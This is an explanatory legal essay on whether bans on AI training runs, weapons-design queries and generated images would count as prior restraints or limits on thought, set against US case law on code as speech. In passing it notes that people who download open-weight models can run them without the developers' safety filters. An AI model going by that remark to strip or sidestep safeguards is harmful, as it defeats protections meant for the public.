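# Can governments ban harmful computations on private computers without restraining thought?

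## What does it mean to ban a computation?

A ban on a computation is a legal rule that forbids people to run certain programs, or to run them for certain purposes or beyond a certain size. Older computer crimes mostly concern what a program does to somebody else, such as breaking into a bank's server. The rules discussed here restrict running the program itself, even in private on a computer the user owns. Most of them concern artificial intelligence (AI), and they range from limits on the size of the models a company may build to criminal penalties for making certain pictures on a laptop. Critics object that people use computers to write, draw and work things out, so a state that decides what a computer may compute comes close to deciding what its owner may say or think. The strength of that objection depends on exactly what a given rule forbids, and therefore on some facts about how computers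 work.

### Programs, models and weights

Computation here means the execution of a program on hardware. A program is a list of instructions that does nothing while it is stored on a disk. When someone starts it, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into an operation that its circuits can perform (such as adding two numbers, copying a value or jumping to another place in the list), carries it out and fetches the next, billions of times a second. Writing a program, publishing it and keeping a copy are all separate acts from running it. A person can write a program with a pencil or print a code-breaking program in a book without ever running it, and people can run programs they can't read.

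People write ordinary software instruction by instruction, but they develop AI models by training them on data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model is a network of simple processing nodes arranged in layers, and each connection between nodes has a strength, a number called a weight. A training program feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This computation is called a training run, and the weights it produces make up the finished model. For a leading model, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A training run can also be small. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, reportedly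 cost the Chinese developer DeepSeek about $10,000 in one case the report describes.

Using the finished model is a separate computation, which engineers call inference. The software loads the weights, takes in the user's question and calculates an answer without changing the weights. A file of weights cannot do this by itself. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of running AI models on local machines, the user also needs a file format that software can load, metadata for interpreting the numbers, and a program to run the model. Someone can therefore possess a model for years without using it, as with the code-breaking program in the book.

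Regulators measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal rule applies to a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations (FLOP) from a machine's speed in operations per second (FLOPS). The threshold that comes up most often below is 10^26 operations. A cluster of chips performing 10^20 operations per second would reach it in about eleven and a half days. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years, so nobody is going to reach it on a home computer.

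### Where a ban can attach

A state can start by regulating hardware, limiting who may buy chips or how many anyone may connect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second, and a third would begin licensing or monitoring at sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, a number that a small firm could own. Hardware is easier to control than model weights, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Customs officers can trace physical goods, whereas weights are files that anyone can copy in moments.

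A ban could also apply to training runs. Governments have already set compute thresholds for them, but so far only to impose duties on developers, not to prohibit training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises the developer's resulting duties as assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The international proposals go further. Four of the eight in *How to Catch a GPU* name a threshold, and all four would prohibit training above it. Their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

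A law could also treat the weights themselves as contraband, whether or not anyone runs them. Such a law would reach many homes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download, only several months behind the best models whose weights companies keep private. Some open-weight models are too large for a desktop computer, but the research group Epoch AI found, in data through August 2025, that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best of six to twelve months earlier. The real lag for these smaller models may be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests.

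A ban can also apply to the use of a trained model, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing compute thresholds, finds that none of them covers inference. A ban on use has to describe what the user is doing with the model, and sometimes why.

A law may also forbid someone to keep an output, such as a picture or a document, regardless of whether it came from a camera, a pencil or a model, so such a law is only incidentally about computers.

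The last stage a government can regulate is publication, and several bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would do so, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from three members of the House, would also have government evaluators test a model before the company deploys it internally, which moves the control from publication to the earlier stage of use.

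### Three sample rules

Real statutes are long and full of exceptions, so three short invented rules will serve as test cases throughout.

The training ban prohibits any training run above 10^26 operations. It aims to prevent future harm from a model so capable that people could do enormous damage with it or lose control of it. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, raises one version of this concern in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argues that as long as researchers remain unsure whether models will act as people intend, nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. The ban affects private computers because companies own most of the data centres large enough for such a run, so "private" in this debate covers corporate data centres as well as home computers. The closest proposal in American politics is the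 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in September 2026.

The number of operations in a training run is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that this is a problem for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, noted that the disclosure covers most of the year's models, not all, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, the training ban as worded would have left most of a leading company's 2026 models lawful.

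The weapons-design ban forbids using a model to work out how to make a mass-casualty weapon. The fear is that a model could supply the expertise that an untrained person lacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Some of these safeguards are filters that the company runs alongside the model to block dangerous questions and answers. A person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter, so a rule that applied only to the companies' own servers would not cover the user it most needs to cover.

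The image ban prohibits generating sexual images of children, even when no real child is depicted. An image of a real child plainly harms that child. For images of invented children, supporters of such laws cite other harms, such as abusers showing the pictures to children to make abuse seem normal, or investigators losing time telling invented victims from real ones. The ban reaches private machines because image generators run on ordinary home computers, where no company sees the request. A federal prosecution in Wisconsin, *United States v. Anderegg*, partly concerns images that a man generated with AI and kept at home.

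Forbidden and permitted computations both consist of additions and multiplications on the processor, so the law has to distinguish them in some other way. The training ban depends on the amount of computation, regardless of content. The weapons-design ban depends on the user's purpose, and the image ban depends on what a picture shows. Courts treat these as very different kinds of rule.

### Restraining expression and controlling thought

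The title question combines two worries. One is that the state may stop expression before it happens. Lawyers call an order or licensing rule that does this a prior restraint, as distinct from punishment afterwards. A filmmaker who is fined for a film has at least published it. But if the filmmaker needs a permit to run the program that would make the film and never gets one, the film is never made, and the public has no way of knowing what it missed. This worry assumes that someone has something to express, and usually that there is an audience for it.

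The other worry, about freedom of thought, arises even when nothing is communicated to anyone else. Suppose a woman puts questions to a model on her own computer, reads the answers and deletes them without telling anyone. If she was thinking by using the model, a rule against it affects freedom of thought, the right to hold and form thoughts, which human rights law treats as absolute, unlike the right to express them. If she was instead operating a machine, as she might operate a lathe, the rule limits conduct, as states routinely do. It is hard to decide which description fits, and that question is separate from whether anyone restrained her speech.

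### How courts take up such a ban

Either complaint has to be about something a government did. *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, explains that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects "the freedom of speech", generally constrains only government action. A company that builds its model to refuse certain requests does not normally violate the amendment, and neither does a cloud provider that closes a customer's account. But the amendment also forbids officials from coercing a company into suppressing somebody else's speech.

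A US court reviewing one of the sample rules would first ask whether the First Amendment covers the forbidden act. The amendment covers making and distributing writing, photographs, films and video games, as well as conduct that carries enough of a message, such as burning a flag in protest. A law that mainly restricts conduct with no expressive element may be entirely exempt from First Amendment review.

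If the First Amendment covers the act, the court then decides whether it protects the act from the law. Some historically recognised categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation, get very little protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment*, a law that regulates only such speech might receive no First Amendment scrutiny, or only the most lenient kind. For most other speech, the outcome depends on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a reason the government must have and how closely the law must fit that reason.

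| Level of scrutiny | Where courts usually apply it | Reason the government needs | How closely the law must fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Conduct with no expressive element | A legitimate one | A rational connection is enough |
| Intermediate | Laws that limit expression without targeting its content; conduct that mixes expression with something else | Important or substantial | Not substantially broader than necessary |
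| Strict | Laws that target the content of expression | Compelling | The least restrictive means available |

Governments rarely satisfy strict scrutiny. They do better under intermediate scrutiny, though the Congressional Research Service calls that a high bar too, and under either test a court may reject a merely conjectural harm. Whether a law targets content therefore matters a good deal. *First Amendment 101* (2026), a primer from the American Civil Liberties Union, classes laws that single out speech by its function or purpose as content-based. The weapons-design ban is worded by purpose, so if using a model counts as speech, the ban's drafters cannot assume that intermediate scrutiny will apply.

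The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, first asks whether the state has interfered with a right that the Convention guarantees. If it has, the state must show that the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is proportionate, which means roughly that it does no more harm than good. In expression cases, the court tends to find an interference fairly readily, and most of the argument is about justification. Freedom of thought is different because the Convention allows limits on how people manifest their beliefs but none on holding a thought. A state cannot justify interfering with thought itself, so the whole dispute is about whether the rule did so.

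## When is a ban a prior restraint?

In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved the term "prior restraint" for orders, from officials or judges, that forbid communications in advance. The government has a much harder time defending a rule that falls under the term. A ban on a computation can fall outside that definition because it punishes people only after they run the computation, or because it forbids something other than communication.

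### Why courts treat restraint in advance as worse

The preference comes partly from English law. In sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England the government licensed all presses and printers, and nobody could lawfully publish anything until a government or church censor had approved it. The common law came to forbid such licensing but still let the state punish printers after publication. Early American decisions suggested that the First Amendment also forbade only restraint in advance. The Supreme Court later rejected this view, so the amendment now limits punishment too, but it still protects people more strongly against restraint in advance.

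There are also practical reasons, several of which the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A prosecutor has to build a case against someone who has already spoken, whereas a licensing system makes the speaker ask a censor for permission. The censor's job is to censor, so he may well care less about free expression than an independent court would. If an appeal is slow or expensive, his refusal is final in practice, even if it is unlawful. An injunction, a court order forbidding a particular person to do something, involves no censor, but a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. Justice William Douglas objected in *Freedman* that this takes the place of a jury trial.

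The Supreme Court first extended the doctrine to injunctions in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near edited the *Saturday Press*, a muckraking Minneapolis newspaper. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota* reports that the police chief stopped vendors from selling it, the paper attacked him for that, and the county attorney then sought an order to shut it down. A state law let courts suppress any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance, and a court forbade Near to publish anything of the kind again. The Supreme Court struck the order down. A court was controlling what a publisher could print in future because of what he had printed in the past, and the justices called that "the essence of censorship". Justice Anthony Kennedy later pointed out in his *Alexander* dissent that the order had in one sense changed little, since Near risked punishment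 only if he broke the same law again. The Court in *Near* left a narrow exception for military secrets in wartime, such as the location of troops.

Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). It held that any system of prior restraints carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", which the government had not overcome. Two justices described a harm that might justify a restraint, which a later court summarised as grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the United States. A serious but general worry about secrecy is therefore not enough, and the government has to show what harm the particular publication would soon cause.

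A penalty can severely harm a speaker without being a prior restraint, as *Alexander* shows. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen shops and theatres in Minnesota that dealt in sexually explicit material. A jury found four magazines and three videotapes obscene and convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offences. The trial court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $100,000 and confiscated his businesses and almost $9 million. He argued that the confiscation was a prior restraint because it closed shops that also sold lawful books and films. The Supreme Court disagreed, because no order forbade him to sell anything in future and he needed nobody's approval to do so. He could open a new shop immediately if he had other money.

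### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on grounds of national security, for the first time in American history as far as he knew. Howard Morland, a freelance writer on nuclear weapons, had written "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin. The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren heard the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

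The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons (along with certain data on nuclear material and energy), except what the government has declassified. Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but a fact about bomb design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it, until officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The act forbids anyone to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data if they have reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. It also lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

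The magazine answered that any diligent person could find everything in the article in public sources. The government replied that harmless pieces of information could become dangerous when combined. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, swore that the manuscript described the essential design of the weapon and that he knew of no public source that did. The magazine's own file on the case, *The United States vs. The Progressive*, reprints opposing affidavits. One suggested that an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the same ideas from public documents and general physics. Another said the basic "secret" was in eleven lines of the manuscript.

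Warren sided with the government. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb, which takes a large industry and a corps of scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and finish sooner. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The deciding factor was a "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which could be repaired later, while a mistaken ruling against the government could result in nuclear annihilation. He suggested that five mediators try to settle the matter, but no settlement followed. On March 26 he forbade publication of the technical passages, which he compared to troop movements in wartime, but left the magazine free to publish the rest of the article.

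This reasoning would justify almost any restraint if the feared disaster were large enough. Warren found that publication would speed up some countries' weapons programmes, but when he compared the two possible mistakes, he gave hardly any weight to how likely a faster programme was to end in war.

The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. In a recording kept by MPR (1979), a Minnesota public radio network, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and published an article about thermonuclear weapons. Knoll's lawyers had told him that the injunction barred him even from saying whether the *Sentinel* article was accurate. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift the injunction. The restraint lasted six months and nineteen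 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that the government gave up its case after other newspapers printed the information, since there was no longer a secret to protect. *The Progressive* published its article in November.

The case is a weak precedent because one trial judge issued a preliminary order and no appeals court ruled on it. It supports the government's view that information can be Restricted Data even if a private citizen put it together, but it does not support a ban on working out such information. Judge Warren acknowledged that people could do so, citing G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He concluded only that one gifted person's ability to work something out does not make it public knowledge, and he never suggested that the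 government could have forbidden Taylor's calculation. The section he applied requires somebody to communicate the data, and it did not bar Morland from knowing it.

The weapons-design ban goes further than that section because it forbids the computation itself. Suppose a woman asks a model on her own computer how to make such a weapon and tells nobody the answer. She has broken the ban, but she probably hasn't communicated anything to "any person", so *Progressive* gives little guidance on her case. A company that ran the model for her on its own servers would be more exposed to liability under that section, since it would arguably have transmitted the answer to her.

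### Licences and permits

A licensing system bans an activity for everyone, and an official then lifts the ban for the people he approves. Maryland controlled films this way. In *Freedman*, a Baltimore cinema operator showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the State Board of Censors. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of the board's procedure. The board had no deadline, and in the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the film was not finally cleared for six months. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, which suggests that distributors who couldn't wait for an appeal had often been right.

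The justices did not rule out film licensing altogether, though Douglas would have done so. They required three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected by the First Amendment.
- Within a short fixed period, he must either issue the licence or go to court himself, and any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for as short a time as possible.
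- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Many permits have nothing to do with censorship, so the U.S. Supreme Court needed a way to identify the ones that do. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, required newspapers to get the mayor's permission every year to place newsracks on public property, and he could attach any conditions he thought "necessary and reasonable". The local paper sued without applying for a permit. Normally the paper would have had to wait for a refusal and show that it was unlawful, but in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) the Court let it challenge the ordinance as a whole, which lawyers call a facial challenge. A paper that needs the mayor's goodwill every year may soften its coverage of him, and if the ordinance sets no standards, nobody can easily prove that he refused a permit for political reasons.

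The Court allowed such challenges only where a law is tied so closely to expression, or to "conduct commonly associated with expression", that officials could readily use it for censorship. A rule requiring building permits is not tied closely enough to expression. A hostile city could still use it to stop an unpopular newspaper from building a new plant, but the newspaper would have to prove that the city had abused the rule in its case.

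Courts are more lenient even toward a permit requirement that affects expression if officials decide without regard to content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the city required permits for large events in public parks, whether rallies or football matches. Such a requirement need not include the *Freedman* safeguards, but it must give officials adequate standards and allow effective court review of their decisions. The D.C. Circuit set out both this rule and *Lakewood*'s in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), a case about software.

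### A licence to break digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film, and supplying tools to do so. Every three years the Librarian of Congress exempts certain uses, such as owners repairing their own devices. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to break locks to look for security flaws, and to publish a book that included code for doing so. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device that defeats the copy protection on video streams. In 2015 neither got the exemption he had requested. They sued, arguing among other things that the exemption process was a system for licensing speech because, for example, a filmmaker who needs a clip from a locked film may not take it until an official approves that kind of use.

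In *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (December 2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the law for the two men while their case went on. It lacked jurisdiction over this argument at that stage, so it did not decide it. The court found that Green no longer faced a credible threat of prosecution, since the government had conceded that his book was lawful. It also found that Huang's claim would probably fail, because the act targets what code does, not what it communicates to a reader, and easily passed intermediate scrutiny.

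In August 2024 the court rejected the licensing argument, holding that the exemption process was not a prior restraint. It reasoned that bypassing a lock is conduct that often has no connection with speech, as when somebody repairs an MRI machine or an alarm clock, whereas a newsrack always distributes speech. The judges compared the act to a law against trespass, which also sometimes hinders protesters. They noted that people who want to use a film clip usually have other means, such as recording the screen or playing the DVD. The decision still allows someone to challenge a particular exemption on the ground that the Librarian chose it for its content or viewpoint.

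People usually break digital locks by running software, so *Green* comes close to deciding whether the state may require permission to run a program. It doesn't settle the question, though, because the court relied on the many uses of lock-breaking that have nothing to do with expression. That argument would be much harder to make about a program ordinarily used to produce pictures or prose.

### Bans, permits and orders on computation

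A criminal ban on running a computation is not a prior restraint in form, because it applies to everyone, nobody needs an official's permission, and courts get involved after the act. All three sample rules work this way. If a legislature turned one of them into a permit system, whether it was a prior restraint would depend on what the permit was for.

Suppose Congress replaced the training ban with a permit for runs above 10^26 operations. If the agency considered only the size of the run and the security of the data centre, the permit would resemble a building permit, and a company challenging it would have to show that the agency had misused it. If the agency could refuse a model because of the opinions it was likely to express, the agency would be more like Lakewood's mayor, although the company would still have to convince a court that training is commonly associated with expression.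 A permit to generate pictures would be easier to challenge, because the official would be doing much the same work as Maryland's film board. A licence to publish is closer still to the old English system, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing for encryption software on that basis.

The same distinction applies to injunctions. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, a court temporarily closed an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem, since prostitution is not expression and the owners could sell the same books elsewhere. An order to halt a training run because the data centre is insecure could be defended in the same way, but an order forbidding a named person to generate any more pictures of the president would look a lot like the one in *Near*.

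### Does punishment silence people just as well?

James Madison argued that a law inflicting penalties on the press would have the same effect as a law authorising prior restraint. Kennedy quoted him in *Alexander* and complained that the majority had turned the First Amendment into "an artifice of categories" while the government destroyed a business full of lawful books. Mayton, in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, weighs the drawbacks of the prior restraint doctrine. The worry is that judges who focus on preventing censorship before publication may uphold harsh criminal laws too easily.

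The objection is a good one for large training runs. A person at home can run a forbidden program and challenge the ban in court afterward, much as Freedman did with his film. But no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run that could send its directors to prison, so the ban would stop the model from being trained as surely as a refused permit would.

A company does not have to break a law to challenge it. Green and Huang sued before anyone had prosecuted them. American courts allow this if the plaintiff intends to do something that the constitution arguably protects and faces a credible threat of prosecution. A criminal ban that is not a prior restraint must still comply with the First Amendment. In *Alexander* the majority still examined the confiscation under what it called "normal First Amendment standards". If running the program counts as expression, the government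 must therefore satisfy intermediate or strict scrutiny, although the speaker loses the heavy presumption against prior restraints and the *Freedman* safeguards.

Requiring permission in advance is sometimes gentler than punishing people afterward, as the D.C. Circuit noted in 2024. Someone who copies part of a film and hopes that a court will later call it fair use is, in the Supreme Court's phrase, rolling the dice, whereas someone covered by an exemption knows beforehand that breaking the film's digital lock is legal. The weapons-design ban raises the same problem for a vaccine researcher whose questions to a model look like those of a person planning an attack. Under a criminal ban, she has to trust a prosecutor, and perhaps a jury, to believe her stated purpose. She might well prefer to apply for a permit. But permit officials would then have to read her questions and judge what she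 meant by them, and the more her work consisted of writing and publishing, the stronger the case for holding those officials to the *Freedman* safeguards.

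## Is running a program a form of speech?

A government has to satisfy intermediate or strict scrutiny only if the act it bans is expression, so anyone who challenges a ban on a computation must first show that running a program can be expression. American courts have debated whether computer code is speech since the 1990s, but nearly all of the cases involved people who wanted to publish a program. Krause (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, reviewed the older decisions and concluded that they had settled less than "code is speech", the programmers' slogan for them, implies.

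### Two professors and their encryption code

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language such as Python that other trained people can read. Before a computer can run it, a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the processor responds to, which hardly anyone reads.

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and counted posting such software on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption algorithm he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with him. They reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers in particular used it to state their hypotheses precisely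 and to check one another's work. The majority accepted that some uses of source code are not expressive, and took no position on object code because it had no evidence of how people might express ideas with it.

The panel disagreed about how much it mattered that the same text also operates a machine. Judge Bright, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that encryption code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that respect. Judge Nelson, dissenting, called the code a "building tool" that an academic could use to show colleagues how his encryption machine worked, but whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

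The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is therefore not binding anywhere, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials had said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but they required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, compared source code to a musical score. Most people can't read a score, but musicians use it to communicate, as programmers do with source code. By that reasoning, the First Amendment covers all source code, even if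 nobody has used a particular program to express an idea. The judges acknowledged that code also does things, but they considered this only when choosing intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules could stand.

The rules restricted exports, so both professors could encrypt messages on their own computers without a licence, and neither was asking for permission to run his program.

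### The DVD program and its three audiences

In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player and extracted the keys that unlocked films. They produced DeCSS, a program that removed the studios' encryption so that a user could copy a film to a hard drive. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted an article about DeCSS on his website, along with the program's source and object code. He said his readers wanted to see the evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

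Eight film studios sued Corley. A trial court barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that carried it, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Green and Huang later challenged. They used only its ban on supplying tools for breaking digital locks, not its ban on breaking them, so the judges never had to decide whether running DeCSS at home is speech.

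They did discuss the point, though. As Krause reads the opinion, it distinguishes three audiences that a programmer might address through code:

- When the programmer addresses the computer, the First Amendment never protects the communication, because giving commands to a processor is not speech.
- When the programmer addresses an ordinary user of the program, protection depends on whether the program conveys something to the user's mind. A program does not qualify merely because somebody has to click on it.
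- When the programmer addresses another programmer, the First Amendment covers the code, in source or object form, because a trained reader can learn something from either.

Corley was publishing for people who could read code, so the First Amendment covered what he did, but he still lost. The judges held that Congress had targeted DeCSS because it could make a computer decrypt a disc, and that this capability was not speech. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. On this view, a file can be speech to its readers and also have a non-speech capability when a computer runs it, and the government may regulate that capability even if doing so restricts some speech.

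### The trading program that did its users' thinking

The rule about addressing a computer came from *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (Sack, 2000), a fraud case that the Second Circuit had decided fourteen months earlier. Vartuli's company sold several versions of a trading system called Recurrence for $1,500 to $4,500. In the software versions, the customer paid a separate service to feed live prices of Swiss franc futures into a home computer. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.) Recurrence analysed the prices and displayed an instruction to buy or sell, which the customer then read to a broker over the phone. The company's advertisements instructed customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing", and in one the company warned that a buyer needed a "lack of ego".

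The company advertised that Recurrence had turned $10,000 into $544,704, but it had calculated such results from hypothetical trades. People who traded real money on the program's signals lost substantial amounts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that regulates these markets, sued Vartuli for fraud and for failing to register his company as a trading adviser. He argued that requiring a software publisher to register was the kind of licensing scheme the First Amendment forbids.

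The court rejected that defence for Recurrence as the company had sold it. The program was designed to get customers to place trades without using their own judgement. Its on-screen words worked much like commands to a circuit, and the judges thought it irrelevant that they triggered a human being instead of a semiconductor. But the trial judge's order had also restricted distributing Recurrence "as speech", and Sack found this part unconstitutional because the trial judge had not first analysed it as a prior restraint. Someone who wanted to study the program for its theory of currency markets would presumably have been receiving speech.

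*Vartuli* is weak support for a general rule about computers. The dispute was over the instructions that a program, Recurrence, gave its customers. The judges assumed that commands to a chip are not speech and reasoned that Recurrence's commands to people were no different. In *Corley* the same court turned that assumption into an express rule, but the defendant had published a program, so the outcome did not depend on whether running one is speech. A later court could fairly treat the sentence about addressing a computer as a passing remark. The assumption is still natural, since someone who sets an alarm clock also gives a machine an instruction, and nobody thinks of that as speech under the Constitution.

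### Files for printing a gun

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company that Cody Wilson co-founded, released plans for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In *Is Code Protected Speech?*, von Sohsten recounts that within days the State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down under the rules on arms exports. The company sued in 2015, arguing that requiring government approval was a prior restraint. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to suspend the rules while the case went on. It reasoned, much as Judge Warren had in the hydrogen bomb case, that wrongly allowing publication would do permanent harm because nobody can recall a file from the internet, whereas a court could later end the harm of wrongly forbidding it. The judges expressly left open whether the files were speech, and the parties settled in 2018.

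New Jersey then passed its own law, which creates two separate crimes. The first is using a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part without a manufacturer's licence. The second is distributing, to an unlicensed person in New Jersey, digital instructions "that may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make one. Because a computer drives the printer, the first crime amounts to a ban on running a certain kind of program with a printer attached, while the second is a ban on sharing the program.

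Defense Distributed sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation whose members wanted the files. They used the First Amendment to challenge limits on distributing the files, and the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, to challenge the ban on printing guns. The challenge to the printing ban failed because they named nobody whom the law had stopped from printing a gun. Although their lawyers were willing to argue that all computer code is protected expression, they did not argue that running the printer was protected expression too.

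On February 12, 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, unanimously upheld the dismissal of the case. Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but she refused to presume that it does. Whoever claims protection has to show that the particular use of the code which the law burdens involves communicating ideas. Purely functional code, with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent", falls outside the amendment altogether, so the government would not have to justify a law against it under any heightened test. To tell expressive uses from functional ones, a court should consider:

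- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The judges did not apply this list to the gun files because the complaint contained too little detail. The plaintiffs had used the term "digital firearms information" for everything on the company's website, from technical design files to plain-text notes about federal gun laws. New Jersey's law does not cover such notes, because they can't program a printer, but the plaintiffs never identified which files it did cover. They distinguished design files, which are not ready to print, from manufacturing files, which are, without saying which of the listed formats belonged to which group. They described what the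 files conveyed only as an "important expression of technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter". The trial judge had told the plaintiffs which facts he needed and offered them a chance to add them, but they declined, so the dismissal was final.

The Third Circuit held that some code is purely functional, but it did not decide whether these files were. Another publisher in New Jersey could still bring a challenge with a fuller complaint. People on both sides of the gun debate have overstated the decision. Everytown Law, whose lawyers favour gun control, went well beyond the ruling with the title *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. On a gun-rights site, Edwards (2026) wrote in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the court had found pure code unprotected because it is not expressive.

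### The challengers' reply

The Second Amendment Foundation complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the judges had relied largely on legal technicalities. In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case. In August the challengers' lawyers, Blackman and Flores, asked the Supreme Court to hear it (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

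Much of Blackman and Flores's argument concerns the order of a court's questions. In *Junger* the judges first accepted that source code was speech, then considered its practical effects when deciding how much the government could restrict it. The Third Circuit considers those effects at the outset, and if the challenger fails at that stage, the government never has to defend its law. They point out that courts do not treat threats or incitement this way. A threat frightens people and incitement can start a riot, but the Supreme Court accepts that both consist of speech and then asks when the state may punish them.

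They also object that a publisher must now supply something like an expert's technical report in the complaint, before either side has gathered evidence. In *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, about two weeks after the decision, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors and denied temporary relief because the pleadings did not contain enough facts to apply them. The objection has some merit, but it is strange coming from these plaintiffs, who turned down an invitation to add such facts. In their petition, they ask whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code", which assumes that the code is communicative, something their complaint failed to show.

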